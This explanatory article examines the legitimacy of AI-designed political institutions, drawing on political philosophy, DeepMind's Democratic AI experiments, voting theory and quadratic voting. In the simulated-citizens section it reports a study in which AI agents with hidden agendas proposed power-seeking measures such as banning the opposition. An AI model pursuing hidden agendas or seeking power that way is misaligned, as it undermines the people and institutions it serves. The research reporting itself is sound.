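# Legitimacy of political institutions designed or recommended by AI systems

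## What is political legitimacy, and how can an AI take part in designing institutions?

Political legitimacy is the moral right of an institution to make and enforce rules for the people under it. A legitimate parliament may tax citizens who voted against the tax, but a gang has no right to take their money, even if it has the power to. In *Legitimacy*, Bagg and Knight (2014) reduce the question to why anyone may tell anyone else what to do. Philosophers have asked this about monarchies and democracies and, more recently, about bodies such as the World Trade Organization.

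AI systems raise the question earlier, when somebody designs the institution. The legal scholars Albert and Frazier, who have advised on constitution-making around the world, say that AI can now write a constitution for any country. They add that the steps in making a constitution call for different amounts of public participation, and they think AI could sensibly help with some of them. A constitution written by AI has no author who belongs to the people it would govern or who answers to them. Whether that is a defect, and whether anything can repair it, depends on what gives any institution its right to rule and on how much of the work the AI did.

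### The right to rule and the belief in it

The German sociologist Max Weber considered a regime legitimate when the people under it believe that it is, whether because it is old, because they have faith in its leaders or because they trust its legality. Researchers can measure this perceived legitimacy with surveys and experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes it from the moral right to rule, and a government can have either without the other. Propaganda can make people believe in a government that has no right to rule them, and a minority that rejects a popular government may be correct to do so. A poll in which most citizens liked an AI's design would therefore be evidence of what they believe, not of the design's moral legitimacy. That evidence would still be useful, because institutions tend not to work when the people under them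 think they are unjustified.

Legitimacy also differs from justice, though philosophers disagree about how. John Rawls thought legitimacy the weaker demand, so a just institution is always legitimate, but an unjust one can be too. Philip Pettit separates the two completely. He considers a state just if it imposes a good social order, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way, so a state can be either without being the other. If Rawls is right, a sufficiently just institution designed by an AI would have the right to govern for that reason alone, although Rawls counts political liberties among the things that justice requires. On Pettit's view, even a perfectly just design could lack that right.

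Legality is easier to establish than legitimacy. A rule is legal when the bodies with the legal power to adopt it followed the correct steps, but a majority can follow every step and still write an electoral law that keeps it in office. Some legal systems try to build legitimacy into legality. Engel (2026) explains in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that in Germany, any interference with freedom or property needs a basis in a statute, and the official who carries it out must be appointed through a chain that leads back to parliament and so to the voters. An AI has no place in that chain, but a statute it drafted does once parliament passes it. The legal question about such a statute may therefore be quick to answer while the moral question stays open.

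Efficiency means reaching a goal with few resources. A government with no right to collect taxes can still have a very efficient tax office.

Philosophers disagree about what people owe a legitimate institution. Most have thought that people owe it obedience. Arthur Applbaum argues that a legitimate authority has the power to change people's legal and moral position, but that a duty to obey does not automatically follow. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane propose a more modest standard for international bodies, which could fairly be called respect. On their account, people have reasons to follow a legitimate institution's rules, or at least not to interfere with others who follow them, and these reasons do not depend on what a particular rule says.

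### Where the right could come from

The classic view is that political legitimacy comes from consent. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that nobody can come under the political power of another without agreeing to it, openly or tacitly. David Hume replied that almost every state began in violence, without its inhabitants' consent. Immanuel Kant, and later Rawls, therefore replaced actual consent with a test of whether everyone could have agreed to a law. A. John Simmons objects that passing this test shows at most that a state is worth having. In his view, only actual consent gives a particular state the right to rule particular people.

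On the procedural view, legitimacy comes from how a decision was made, for example by a process that treats citizens as equals. The purest version holds that any outcome of a fair democratic process is legitimate, because people who disagree deeply have no shared standard for judging outcomes. David Estlund objects that flipping a coin is also fair. Defenders reply that democracy is fair in a way that a coin flip is not. Thomas Christiano argues that only democracy publicly treats people as equals.

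On the instrumental view, an institution's legitimacy depends on the quality of its results. Jeremy Bentham asked whether a law adds to the happiness of the citizens. In Joseph Raz's subtler version, an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. An AI that forecasts well looks like a promising candidate for this kind of authority, as does a committee of experts. Rawls and Jeremy Waldron object that an argument from total benefit will persuade the people who gain but gives those who lose no reason to accept it.

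Many philosophers combine the two. Estlund requires a procedure that people with any reasonable point of view could accept as the best, or nearly the best, at reaching good decisions. Fabienne Peter starts from the case of an elected government that fails to protect its population from climate change, and argues that legitimacy depends on more than respect for the citizens' will.

Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher most closely associated with deliberative democracy, also bases legitimacy on both process and result, but he puts public argument at the centre. Citizens must be able to take part in justifying the laws that bind them, and their discussion has authority partly because they can expect it to produce reasonably good results. A finished design that nobody had debated would fall short on this view, even if it were excellent. Later debate might make up for that, provided citizens could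 still change the design.

### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists classify legitimacy differently. Engel sets out a division that began with Fritz Scharpf, who distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from participation, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving problems. Defenders of the European Union appealed to output legitimacy, because its institutions have only a partial and indirect mandate from voters but had achievements such as the common market. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, meaning the quality of the process by which officials make and apply rules.

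Input and throughput resemble the procedural view, and output resembles the instrumental one. But the division usually describes why people accept an institution, so it belongs with perceived legitimacy. For an electoral system that an AI designed, input would cover whether voters or their representatives chose the goals and made the final decision. Throughput would cover whether the drafting was open and whether outsiders could check the calculations. Output would cover how well the new parliament worked.

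Engel and colleagues tested in a laboratory how much people value input for its own sake. Participants earned money at a tedious task and owed 30 percent of it in tax, which was donated to organisations from a list of ten. By default, a random draw picked the recipient. For a small payment, participants could move to a regime in which their votes counted: in one version the most popular organisation received all the money, in another the top three shared it, and in a third each organisation's share grew with its votes. The more influence a regime gave participants, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. Most of them also believed, correctly, that the others would vote for organisations they themselves found acceptable, and Engel and colleagues conclude that participants wanted a say mainly to steer the money rather than for its own sake. If this holds in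 politics, people might give up some influence to an AI that reliably delivered what they wanted. It probably holds less well where people expect to be outvoted, since the participants had rather similar tastes.

### What an AI can do in the design of institutions

The smallest role an AI can play is as a research tool. Coan and Surden (2025) describe how a user can give a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) the text of the US Constitution and the relevant precedents, then ask whether an abortion regulation is constitutional. In the abstract of the same article, *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2024), they caution that the answers change a great deal with the wording of the request and in response to counterarguments. The person who frames the question therefore keeps much of the influence over the answer, and may not realize it.

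An AI can act as a drafter, writing the text of a law or constitution. In 2023, Costa Rican lawmakers who wanted to draw attention to the need for AI regulation told ChatGPT to "think like a lawyer" and write a bill in line with the constitution. They sent the result to the legislature word for word, according to The Star's *A law on AI — created by AI* (2023). AI drafting has also extended to constitutions, at least as an exercise. Canopy Forum's *The Ethical Spirit of AI Constitutionalism* (2025) is a scholar's account of a dialogue with ChatGPT, begun in April 2024, about a new constitution for Louisiana.

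A recommender goes further and proposes which rules to change. The United Arab Emirates has announced such a system. According to *AI in Parliament*, an online article based on Financial Times reporting, the government plans to have AI suggest amendments to existing laws under the supervision of a new Regulatory Intelligence Office, and hopes to cut lawmaking time by 70 percent. This efficiency target does not specify who decides which suggestions become law.

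An optimiser searches for the rule that best achieves a goal set by somebody else, so whoever sets the goal makes a large part of the political decision. Most examples come from research. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, the introduction to a handbook, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) describe work by Talmon and colleagues on automating the design of voting rules, so that the rules reflect past patterns, the satisfaction of a community or human values. They also concede that there is no established science for choosing which goal to optimise, and doubt that a single goal can do justice to a society.

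Finally, an AI can hold an office, at least in name. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence to Diella, a system that a state agency had built as an assistant for online public services. Rama said that Diella would free public tenders of corruption, and the government planned to hand over procurement work gradually. The presidential decree behind the appointment put the prime minister in charge of creating and running the virtual minister, so a human is still accountable for it. Diella was still in post in autumn 2026. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported that Rama promoted it at the UN General Assembly that September as a way to make services more accessible and the state more accountable. A week earlier, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the agency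 behind Diella was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging. The allegation concerns people at the agency and may not be upheld, but an artificial official can be no more independent than the people who build and operate it.

Diella was intended to apply rules about tenders rather than design them. A company that loses a tender unfairly can appeal, and voters can punish the government responsible. An electoral law, by contrast, determines who sits in the parliament that hears complaints about it, and those who win under it have little reason to change it. In that respect, designing rules is a greater power than applying them. It is also easier to refuse, because a draft binds nobody until a person or body with authority adopts it.

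That moment of adoption is a safeguard only if the people who adopt the draft can see what is in it. Engel expects them to catch plain factual errors, but worries more about values. He and his colleagues gave four leading language models three versions of the trolley problem, a set of thought experiments about sacrificing one person to save five. When the sacrifice took only the pull of a lever, all four models chose it more often than human participants did. When it meant pushing someone off a bridge, or giving up one patient for five others, Anthropic's model Claude seldom chose it, while the other three often did. Engel traces such differences to training choices that the companies do not disclose. Trolley problems are very different from electoral law, so the experiment does not show how these models would divide up seats. But it makes it likely that two governments with the same problem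 could receive different advice because they used different models.

AI companies write "constitutions" for their own models, but these shape the behaviour of a product and do not govern a people. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* examines one example, the 79-page document that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026.

### The deadlocked parliament

A hypothetical country has a parliament of 200 members, each elected by a single district in which the candidate with the most votes wins. Three elections in a row have left two large parties short of a majority and unwilling to work together, and the country has had no budget for two years. A cross-party committee asks an AI for a new electoral system that would make governments easier to form and match each party's seats more closely to its votes.

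The AI returns a proposal with a draft statute. Districts would elect 120 members, and the other 80 would come from party lists, allocated to bring each party's total close to its share of the national vote. A party with less than 5 percent would get no list seats. Using thousands of simulated elections, the AI estimates an 85 percent chance that a government forms within sixty days, compared with 40 percent under the present rules. It also identifies who would lose seats. A regional party with 6 percent of the national vote, nearly all of it in one corner of the country, now holds 22 seats and would keep about 13.

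The committee's two goals conflict, because a closer match between votes and seats tends to let more parties into the legislature, which makes governments harder to form. The committee never said how much of one goal it would give up for the other. The 5 percent threshold is a compromise between them that no politician chose.

Suppose parliament adopts the system. The regional party's voters did not consent to it, and the forecast benefits go largely to other people. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that citizens who lose a properly conducted vote should conclude that they had misjudged the common good, but this is a lot to ask when the majority relied on simulations it could not check itself. Respect, in Buchanan and Keohane's modest sense, would require only that these voters follow the new rules, or at least not obstruct them, even though they think the rules are bad. They could still campaign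 against the system. What would have to be true for them to owe the system this respect?

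## What happened when AI-designed rules were put to a vote in experiments?

The regional party's voters might have more reason to respect the new electoral system if people had tried both systems and voted for the new one. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran roughly this kind of experiment with a four-player game in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). They trained an AI to invent a rule for sharing out a common fund, then let people play under it and vote between it and rules that humans had made. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works back to the rules, or mechanism, that would produce it. Here the desired outcome was winning the vote, hence the name Democratic AI.

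### The game

In each round, four players receive some coins, called their endowment. One player always receives 10. The other three all receive the same amount, between 2 and 10, so in most games one player is richer than the rest. Each player decides in private how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and a referee pays it out according to some rule. Players' bonus payments depend on the coins they end up with.

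If the referee splits the fund equally, a player who contributes one coin adds 1.6 coins to the fund but gets only 0.4 back. The group earns most when everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others contribute, which economists call free riding.

Koster and colleagues compared three rules from political philosophy. The strict egalitarian rule splits the fund equally. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times their contribution. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players in proportion to the fraction of their endowment they contributed, on the principle that people should be held responsible for their choices but not for what they started with.

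Suppose the endowments are 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins. The rich player contributes 5 coins and the poor players contribute everything they have. The 11 coins grow to 17.6. The fractions contributed are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 3.5, so under the liberal egalitarian rule the rich player gets one seventh of the fund and each poor player gets two sevenths.

| Rule | Paid to the rich player | Paid to each poor player | Rich player's total, with the 5 coins kept | Rich player's total after contributing nothing |
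|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 12.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10.0 |

The rich player gains from contributing only under the libertarian rule, which also pays the poor players least. The liberal egalitarian rule pays the poor players most, but their payout drops from 5.0 to 3.2 if the rich player stops contributing. Real players largely followed these incentives. Contributions fell over ten rounds under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poor players soon learned to contribute, while the rich player's contributions stayed flat. A popular rule would have to treat the poor players well and still keep the rich player contributing, because only the rich player could fill the fund.

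### Training a rule to win votes

Training the AI on live games would have cost too much, so Koster and colleagues first built simulated players. They used records from about 4,000 pilot games to train neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, to predict what a person would contribute next. The simulated players also had to vote. In the pilots, the best predictor of a vote was how much a player had received relative to his or her endowment. A simulated player was therefore more likely to choose rule A over rule B the more its relative payout under A exceeded its relative payout under B.

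To find a strong opponent, the researchers made a hundred candidates by mixing the three philosophical rules in different proportions. They then ran elections between the candidates among the simulated players, and the liberal egalitarian rule won.

The researchers then trained the AI by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts itself through trial and error to earn more reward. In each round, the AI received each player's endowment and contribution and set the share of the fund each would get. Its reward was the number of simulated votes it won against the liberal egalitarian rule. After 10,000 adjustments, they froze the AI and tested it with new human players. They also added data from human games to the simulation and repeated the cycle.

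The resulting rule was close to liberal egalitarianism. It paid players broadly according to the fraction of their endowment they contributed, but returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. The rich player in the example, who gave 5 of 10 coins, is right at that threshold. The rule compensates people for a poor start and heavily penalizes free riders, a combination that doesn't belong to any standard theory of justice.

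### The elections

Each group played ten practice rounds with an equal split, then ten rounds under each of two referees. The players then voted for the referee they wanted for four final paid rounds. The AI's rule won 66.2 percent of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8 percent against the libertarian rule, and 54.5 percent against the liberal egalitarian rule, the strongest of the three. Its share against the liberal egalitarian rule varied with inequality, from 64.5 percent when players had equal endowments to 47.4 percent under the greatest inequality, where neither rule had a reliable lead.

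Koster and colleagues also tested whether people with some practice could do as well as the AI. They trained 61 former players for about an hour to share out the fund and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Then 244 new players, with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, tried both the AI and a human referee. The AI won 62.4 percent of their votes. In the preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), the figure is 63.3 percent. The human referees were more reluctant than the AI to give the rich player a low payout, and they did too little to reward poor players who contributed most of what they had.

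A further comparison suggests that training on human data mattered. The researchers trained a second AI on simulated players who adjusted their contributions to maximise their own earnings, rather than on players that imitated real people. When endowments were unequal, the second AI paid mainly the poor players and gave little to the rich one. Although this seemed to favour three out of four voters, rich players quickly stopped contributing, everyone was worse off, and 57.2 percent of participants preferred the original AI's rule.

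Koster and colleagues describe these contests as majoritarian elections, but each vote within a group only raised the chance that a rule would be used. If three of the four players chose the AI's rule, the group had a 75 percent chance of playing under it again. This removed any reason to vote strategically and gave a lone dissenter a one in four chance of getting their preferred rule. The majorities appear only in the totals across hundreds of separate groups. Unlike the losing side in a referendum, nobody had to live under a rule simply because most people had voted for it.

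### What the votes did not test

The players did not know that an AI had designed one of the rules. Their screens labelled the referees "A" and "B", so the votes show which rule players preferred, but not whether they would accept an AI as its author. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that players might have preferred the human referees if they had known which was which.

Players learned what a referee did by playing under it, because no one explained the rules in words. In one respect this is better than an ordinary referendum, where voters have to judge a system they have never lived under. But people sometimes react differently to a rule they read about than to one they experience, and a country would have to publish its electoral law before using it.

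The researchers made most of the decisions that would be political in real life. They chose the game, the growth factor, the rival rules and the electorate of paid online workers in Britain and the United States. Players could not propose another rule or amend the AI's. Their own relative payouts also predicted their votes so well that it's unclear how much anything besides self-interest mattered. This fits Engel's finding that participants wanted a say mainly to influence where the money went.

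Koster and colleagues warn of majority tyranny, in which an AI rewarded for winning votes could learn to favour the many at the expense of the few. They consider the problem less acute in their game because the minority there is the rich player, and they suggest changing the AI's objective to protect minorities, as the law often does. As the second AI's failure showed, the rich player was safe from exploitation because the others needed those 10 coins. A minority with nothing that the majority needs would have no such protection, and a vote-maximising AI might lose no votes by ignoring it.

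"Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI" also denies that its results support "AI government", in which AI systems make policy without human intervention. It describes Democratic AI as a research method for developing policies and says that elected representatives should remain responsible for putting them into practice. This distinction is sensible, but it may be less reassuring than it seems, because who would gain and who would lose in the game was decided during development.

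### The common-pool planner

In a later study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), the same group trained an AI, this time to maximise players' total earnings without regard to votes. Each round, the AI decided how much of a pool of up to 200 units to give each of four players. Players could keep what they got or return some of it, and whatever they returned grew by 40 percent. If the pool ran out, there was nothing left to hand out.

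Simple rules did badly. Equal handouts encouraged free riding, and only 5 percent of those games still had all four players active after 40 rounds. When handouts were proportional to what each player had last returned, more games survived, but a player who returned nothing even once could never rejoin. None of those games finished with all four players active. Under the AI, players earned about 150 percent more than under the proportional rule. Inequality was also lower, with a Gini coefficient (0 when everyone has the same) of just over 0.2 instead of just under 0.4.

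Even the researchers who trained the AI found its policy hard to explain. They studied its behaviour and found that it shared more equally when the pool was full and became stricter as the pool shrank. It cut off players who returned nothing, usually for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer to draw them back in. The researchers expressed the first pattern as a formula in which a fraction *w* of the pool is shared equally and the rest is divided in proportion to what players last returned. The fraction is *w* = (*R*/200)²², where *R* is the size of the pool. Because the exponent is so large, the rule stays strict until the pool is almost full. It shares everything equally at 200 units, about a third at 190, and about a tenth at 180.

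This simple rule earned players about as much as the AI did. The researchers then trained a new AI on more data. It earned players slightly more than the simple rule but distributed the money less equally. Players rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand, and they were more willing to play under it again.

Separate groups of players each tried one rule and filled in a questionnaire about it. Because no one chose between the rules, the experiment can't establish that people will give up some money for a rule they can understand. The researchers also deliberately told players less about the AI. Players under the simple rule read how handouts would change with the size of the pool, while players under the AI read only that it aimed to let everyone make as much money as possible. The simple rule's higher ratings could be due to the rule itself, its more equal results or the better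 explanation. The study does show that an explainable rule need not perform much worse than the AI.

It also suggests that an AI could search for a policy, and people could then work out why it succeeds and write their own version. A minister could defend the simple rule in parliament, but could defend the AI's policy only by pointing to its results. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, repeated the procedure on networks with many overlapping pools and were again able to reduce the AI's policy to simpler rules. But their players were all simulated, so nobody knows whether people would like these rules or even behave as the simulation assumes.

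### Later designers

Both DeepMind systems are old by the standards of 2026. Each was a specialised network trained for a single game, and neither could have drafted a law. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes a successor to Democratic AI that relies less on the researchers' intuitions. It starts from a random rule, collects people's votes between two versions of it, trains an improved rule on simulated copies of those voters, and repeats. After about seven cycles, it produced a rule more popular than strong human-made alternatives. Researchers no longer need to pick a good rival rule by hand, though somebody still has to choose the game and the electorate.

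In their review, Tacchetti and colleagues write that training an AI on votes gives "only a limited version of democracy" because it overlooks deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. They also warn that people who know their behaviour will be used to train a rule may act differently to sway the result. A political party would have much more reason to do this than players in an online game.

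More recently, Thach, Sha and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, used a language model to design rules for votes in which residents decide how a city should spend part of its budget. The model writes a voting rule as computer code, a program scores it, and the model bases new attempts on the better rules. The score rewards total satisfaction and penalises unfairness. Fairness here means roughly that if, say, a tenth of the voters agree on projects costing no more than a tenth of the budget, each of them should end up at least as satisfied as those projects would have made them. On more than 600 real cases from the United States, Canada, Poland and the Netherlands, the model's rules generally produced more satisfaction than existing rules and were about as fair as the existing fair ones.

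These were real ballots, which are much more realistic evidence than choices about coins in a game. But residents had cast them under the rules their cities used at the time, and some might have voted differently under a new rule. They voted on parks and roads, and nobody asked them about the rule itself. Thach and colleagues decided how much unfairness to allow in exchange for more satisfaction, and people may dispute whether that is a technical decision.

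People can read code, which gives it one advantage over a trained network. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) gives this as the main reason for having language models write mechanisms as programs. But it leaves human feedback to future work, so in this respect it is a step back from Democratic AI, where people had a vote.

### Simulated citizens

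Some researchers have also used language models in place of human voters. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) had one model set income tax rates for up to a hundred others, which played workers with ages, jobs and opinions based on US census data. Its taxes produced more welfare, as the researchers defined it, than a standard formula from economics. Welfare rose further when the simulated workers could vote each year to keep or replace the tax-setting model.

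Srinivasan and Patapati (2025), in *Democracy-in-Silico*, simulated a whole political system. Seventeen AI agents, including ten citizens, four legislators and a prime minister, went through ten legislative sessions with a budget crisis and a water shortage. The researchers gave the agents traumatic memories and hidden agendas, then scored their speeches and bills for signs of power-seeking, such as proposals to ban the opposition from a debate. The average score was 1.85 with a minimal constitution and unmoderated debate. It fell to 0.92 under a charter that required minority participation and put public welfare first, and to 0.45 when the researchers also added an AI mediator.

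The charter took effect because the researchers wrote its principles into the instructions of the agents playing legislators and ministers, and language models are built to follow instructions. A human politician can read a constitution and look for ways around it, so the result may not show that good constitutions restrain politicians. The score also depended on what the agents said and wrote, so a charter full of talk about minority rights could lower it just by changing their vocabulary. Srinivasan and Patapati advise caution because they ran few simulations and their score could miss subtler manipulation. All three systems for which they report figures used first-past-the-post elections, so the deadlocked parliament can't use the figures to choose between electoral systems.

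Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested how closely such agents resemble people by putting twelve language models through classic experiments, including a game with the same basic payoff as the equal split in Democratic AI. In that game, people typically contribute about half their coins at the start and near 15 percent ten rounds later. Eight of the eleven models with complete results started close to the human level. None ended close to the human level, and seven contributed more at the end than at the beginning. When players could pay to punish one another, which makes people contribute more, several models contributed less. In another game, listing the two possible actions in the opposite order cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

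The models in that test were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and the best models of late 2026 may do better. Still, the pattern is worrying for anyone who wants to design institutions this way, because a rule's success depends on how people adapt to it over time, and the simulated citizens got that wrong. *General Social Agents* (2025) found a similar gap when it compared AI agents with human participants in newly invented games. People mostly split fairly evenly between two options, while ordinary AI agents favoured the same one in nearly every game. The agents' average error was about 26 percentage points.

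Simulated players have worked well in one setting, the common-pool study. The networks predicted almost exactly how new human groups would fare, even under a rule that had not existed when the networks were trained. But they had been trained on hundreds of games in which real people played the same game. Without such data, a simulation can recommend policies that no electorate would tolerate. Tacchetti and colleagues cite the AI Economist, an earlier tax-setting system whose simulated workers maximised only their own utility. It produced tax rates above 50 percent for everyone and up to 80 percent for people on lower incomes.

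The committee in the deadlocked parliament should therefore ask how its 85 percent estimate was produced. If the AI's simulated voters and parties were modelled on how real ones behaved after similar reforms elsewhere, the estimate deserves some weight. If they were language models simulating voters, it may describe the first election under the new system fairly well but the third one badly, because by then parties would have merged or split to suit the 5 percent threshold and voters would have learned which votes were wasted.

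## Is choosing a voting rule or a market a technical question?

Even if a simulation perfectly predicted every voter's ballot, the committee would still have to choose a rule for turning those ballots into a result. Two reasonable rules can produce different winners from the same ballots.

### One hundred ballots

A hundred voters rank three candidates. Forty rank them A, B, C; 35 rank them C, B, A; and 25 rank them B, C, A.

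Under plurality rule, A wins because it has the most first-place votes, 40. In a runoff, the top two candidates, A and C, go to a second round. B's 25 supporters switch to C, and C beats A by 60 votes to 40. Pairwise comparison matches each candidate against each of the others. B wins because it beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35.

Each winner has a decent claim and a serious weakness. A has the largest group of devoted supporters, but 60 voters rank A last. C wins a majority in the final round but would lose heavily to B. Nobody ranks B last, but only a quarter of the voters rank B first. A computer can count the ballots correctly under all three rules, but counting can't settle whether a winner ought to have many devoted supporters or few opponents.

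With only two options there is much less room for argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that works for any combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and never moves against an option that gains support (if there was a tie, the extra support breaks it). Anyone who accepts these four conditions has to accept majority rule, but people sometimes have good reasons to reject one. Many countries require a two-thirds majority to amend the constitution, which deliberately favours the existing text over the amendment.

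### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow found a new way to study choices among three or more options. Earlier writers had mostly examined voting rules one at a time. Arrow listed conditions that a good rule might have to meet and asked which rules met them all. In his framework, a rule takes every voter's ranking of the options and produces a collective ranking. The conditions, in their modern form, are these:

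- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a consistent ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter prefers *x* to *y*, then *x* ranks above *y* in the result.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how voters rank those two against each other.
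- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else prefers.

Arrow proved that when two or more voters (but not infinitely many) face at least three options, no rule meets all five.

The hundred ballots show how familiar rules fail. Suppose B's 25 supporters moved C to the top and voted C, B, A. They already preferred C to A, so no voter's ranking of those two has changed. Yet plurality rule now puts C ahead of A instead of behind, which violates independence. Pairwise comparison satisfies independence but can violate social ordering. Suppose instead that B's supporters kept their original ballots and C's 35 supporters voted C, A, B. Then A would beat B by 75 to 25, B would beat C by 65 to 35, and C would beat A by 60 to 40, so every candidate would lose to another. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered such cycles in 1785.

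The original ballots produce no cycle because the candidates fit on a line with B in the middle, and every voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that pairwise majorities never cycle when preferences have this shape. One way around Arrow's theorem is therefore to give up unrestricted domain. This is reasonable if the options are tax rates, since someone who wants 20 percent will usually prefer 30 to 40, but less so if they are whole constitutions, which differ in many ways at once.

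Arrow's theorem leaves plenty of rules that meet four of its conditions, and some of them may be good enough. The political scientist William Riker therefore went too far when he took the theorem as proof that government by the will of the people is an illusion. Arrow himself called his conditions "value judgments", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) notes, and recognised that they are not always desirable.

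No voting rule can meet all of Arrow's conditions, however much computing power an AI has. An AI asked for the best rule therefore has to give up a condition, and choosing which one is a political decision. It could instead describe several rules and explain which condition each one fails. If it names only one rule, it makes that decision for the user, who may not know there was a choice.

### Honest and dishonest ballots

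Arrow's theorem concerns how to combine the rankings voters report, but voters don't always report them honestly. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently studied rules that accept every possible combination of rankings, always pick exactly one winner, allow at least three options to win, and have no dictator. They proved that under any such rule, there is some set of ballots where a voter can get a result he or she prefers by submitting a false ranking.

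The runoff among the hundred voters is an example. If everyone votes honestly, C wins, which is the worst result for A's 40 supporters. Suppose eight of them rank B first instead. A now has 32 first places, B has 33 and C has 35, so A is eliminated and B beats C by 65 to 35. The eight get their second choice instead of their last. The theorem is about a single voter, who in this case is the eighth. If only seven had switched, A would have stayed in and lost to C.

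Gibbard and Satterthwaite did not show how often voters could gain by voting dishonestly, or that they would know enough to do so. A designer can still make dishonesty rarer or riskier. Electing the first choice on a randomly drawn ballot would make honesty perfectly safe, but few people would want a parliament chosen that way. A forecast that assumes sincere votes may therefore mislead the committee, because people may vote differently in the actual election.

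### Paying for votes with credits

A ranking shows that a voter prefers A to B but not by how much. Arrow deliberately left out strength of preference because he saw no meaningful way to compare one person's with another's. But Amartya Sen argued from Arrow's theorem that good collective decisions need richer information than rankings. Quadratic voting is meant to collect some of that information by charging for votes. The economist Glen Weyl developed the idea and promoted it with Eric Posner in their book *Radical Markets*.

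In the usual version of quadratic voting, each voter receives the same number of credits to spread over several issues, and casting *n* votes on an issue takes *n*² credits. With 100 credits, a voter can cast 10 votes on one issue or 5 on each of four. If thirty people cast 3 votes each against a proposal and sixty people cast 1 each in favour, the thirty win by 90 votes to 60.

Because *n* votes on an issue cost *n*² credits, someone who cares twice as much about the issue will buy about twice as many votes. The first vote costs 1 credit, the second 3, the third 5, and the *n*th 2*n* − 1. Suppose each extra vote is worth *v* credits to a voter. The voter will keep buying until the next vote costs more than *v*, which happens at about *v*/2 votes. If every vote cost the same, people with strong feelings would spend all their credits on one issue, and if the price rose much faster, strong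 feelings would count for too little.

This reasoning assumes that a credit is worth the same to everybody. In versions where votes cost money, that is false, because a millionaire will hardly notice a price that keeps a poor voter away. Giving everyone the same number of credits removes that problem but changes what the votes measure. The only other use for a credit is on another issue on the ballot, so the votes show how much people care about one issue compared with the others, not how much they care compared with other people. A voter who cares desperately about all four issues and a voter who cares mildly about all four will both cast 5 votes on each.

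Whoever writes the ballot therefore has a good deal of power. Members of a minority can each cast 10 votes to defend their language, but only 5 votes on each issue if the same ballot also threatens their schools, land and place of worship.

Collusion is another weakness. A voter acting alone spends 100 credits to cast ten votes for a cause. But ten voters with ten different causes can agree that each will cast one vote for every cause. Each cause then gets ten votes, and each voter spends only 10 credits. Fake accounts have the same effect. The system therefore needs a reliable register of voters and probably a secret ballot.

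The deepest objection is about equal standing. The sixty people who lost to thirty might say that a citizen's vote should not count for less because someone else feels more strongly. A defender can reply that everyone started with the same budget, and that the sixty chose to save their credits for other things. That reply is good for deciding which parks to build first but poor for deciding who may marry, since people shouldn't have to outspend their neighbours to keep a right.

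Real uses have mostly been of the first kind. In 2019 the Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives had more than a hundred spending bills and not enough money for all of them. Each member received 100 tokens to spend under the quadratic rule, and a bill on equal pay ranked first. The result guided the party's priorities, but the bills still had to pass through the ordinary process. Taiwan's government has used quadratic voting to help choose projects in a public technology competition. In both cases someone had already decided who could vote and which options they could vote on. An AI that recommended the rule for a wider purpose would have to settle both questions.

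### Voting on values, betting on beliefs

*Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson 2000) proposes futarchy, a form of government meant to separate values from technique altogether. Elected representatives would define national welfare and oversee its measurement, and speculators would determine which policies were likely to raise it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, told the Clearer Thinking podcast that democracy combines both people's values and their information, and that he wants to replace only the way it combines information, which he said it does badly.

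Suppose the definition of welfare gives the country a score out of 100, and somebody proposes the new electoral system. Traders can buy and sell a contract that pays $1 for each point the country scores in five years' time. The contract trades in two markets. Trades in one count only if the country adopts the system, and trades in the other count only if it doesn't. After a fixed period, the contract costs $62 in the first market and $58 in the second. Traders evidently expect a score four points higher with the system than without it, so the country adopts it. Everyone who traded in the second market gets their money back. Five years later the score is 65, and a trader who bought at $62 makes $3.

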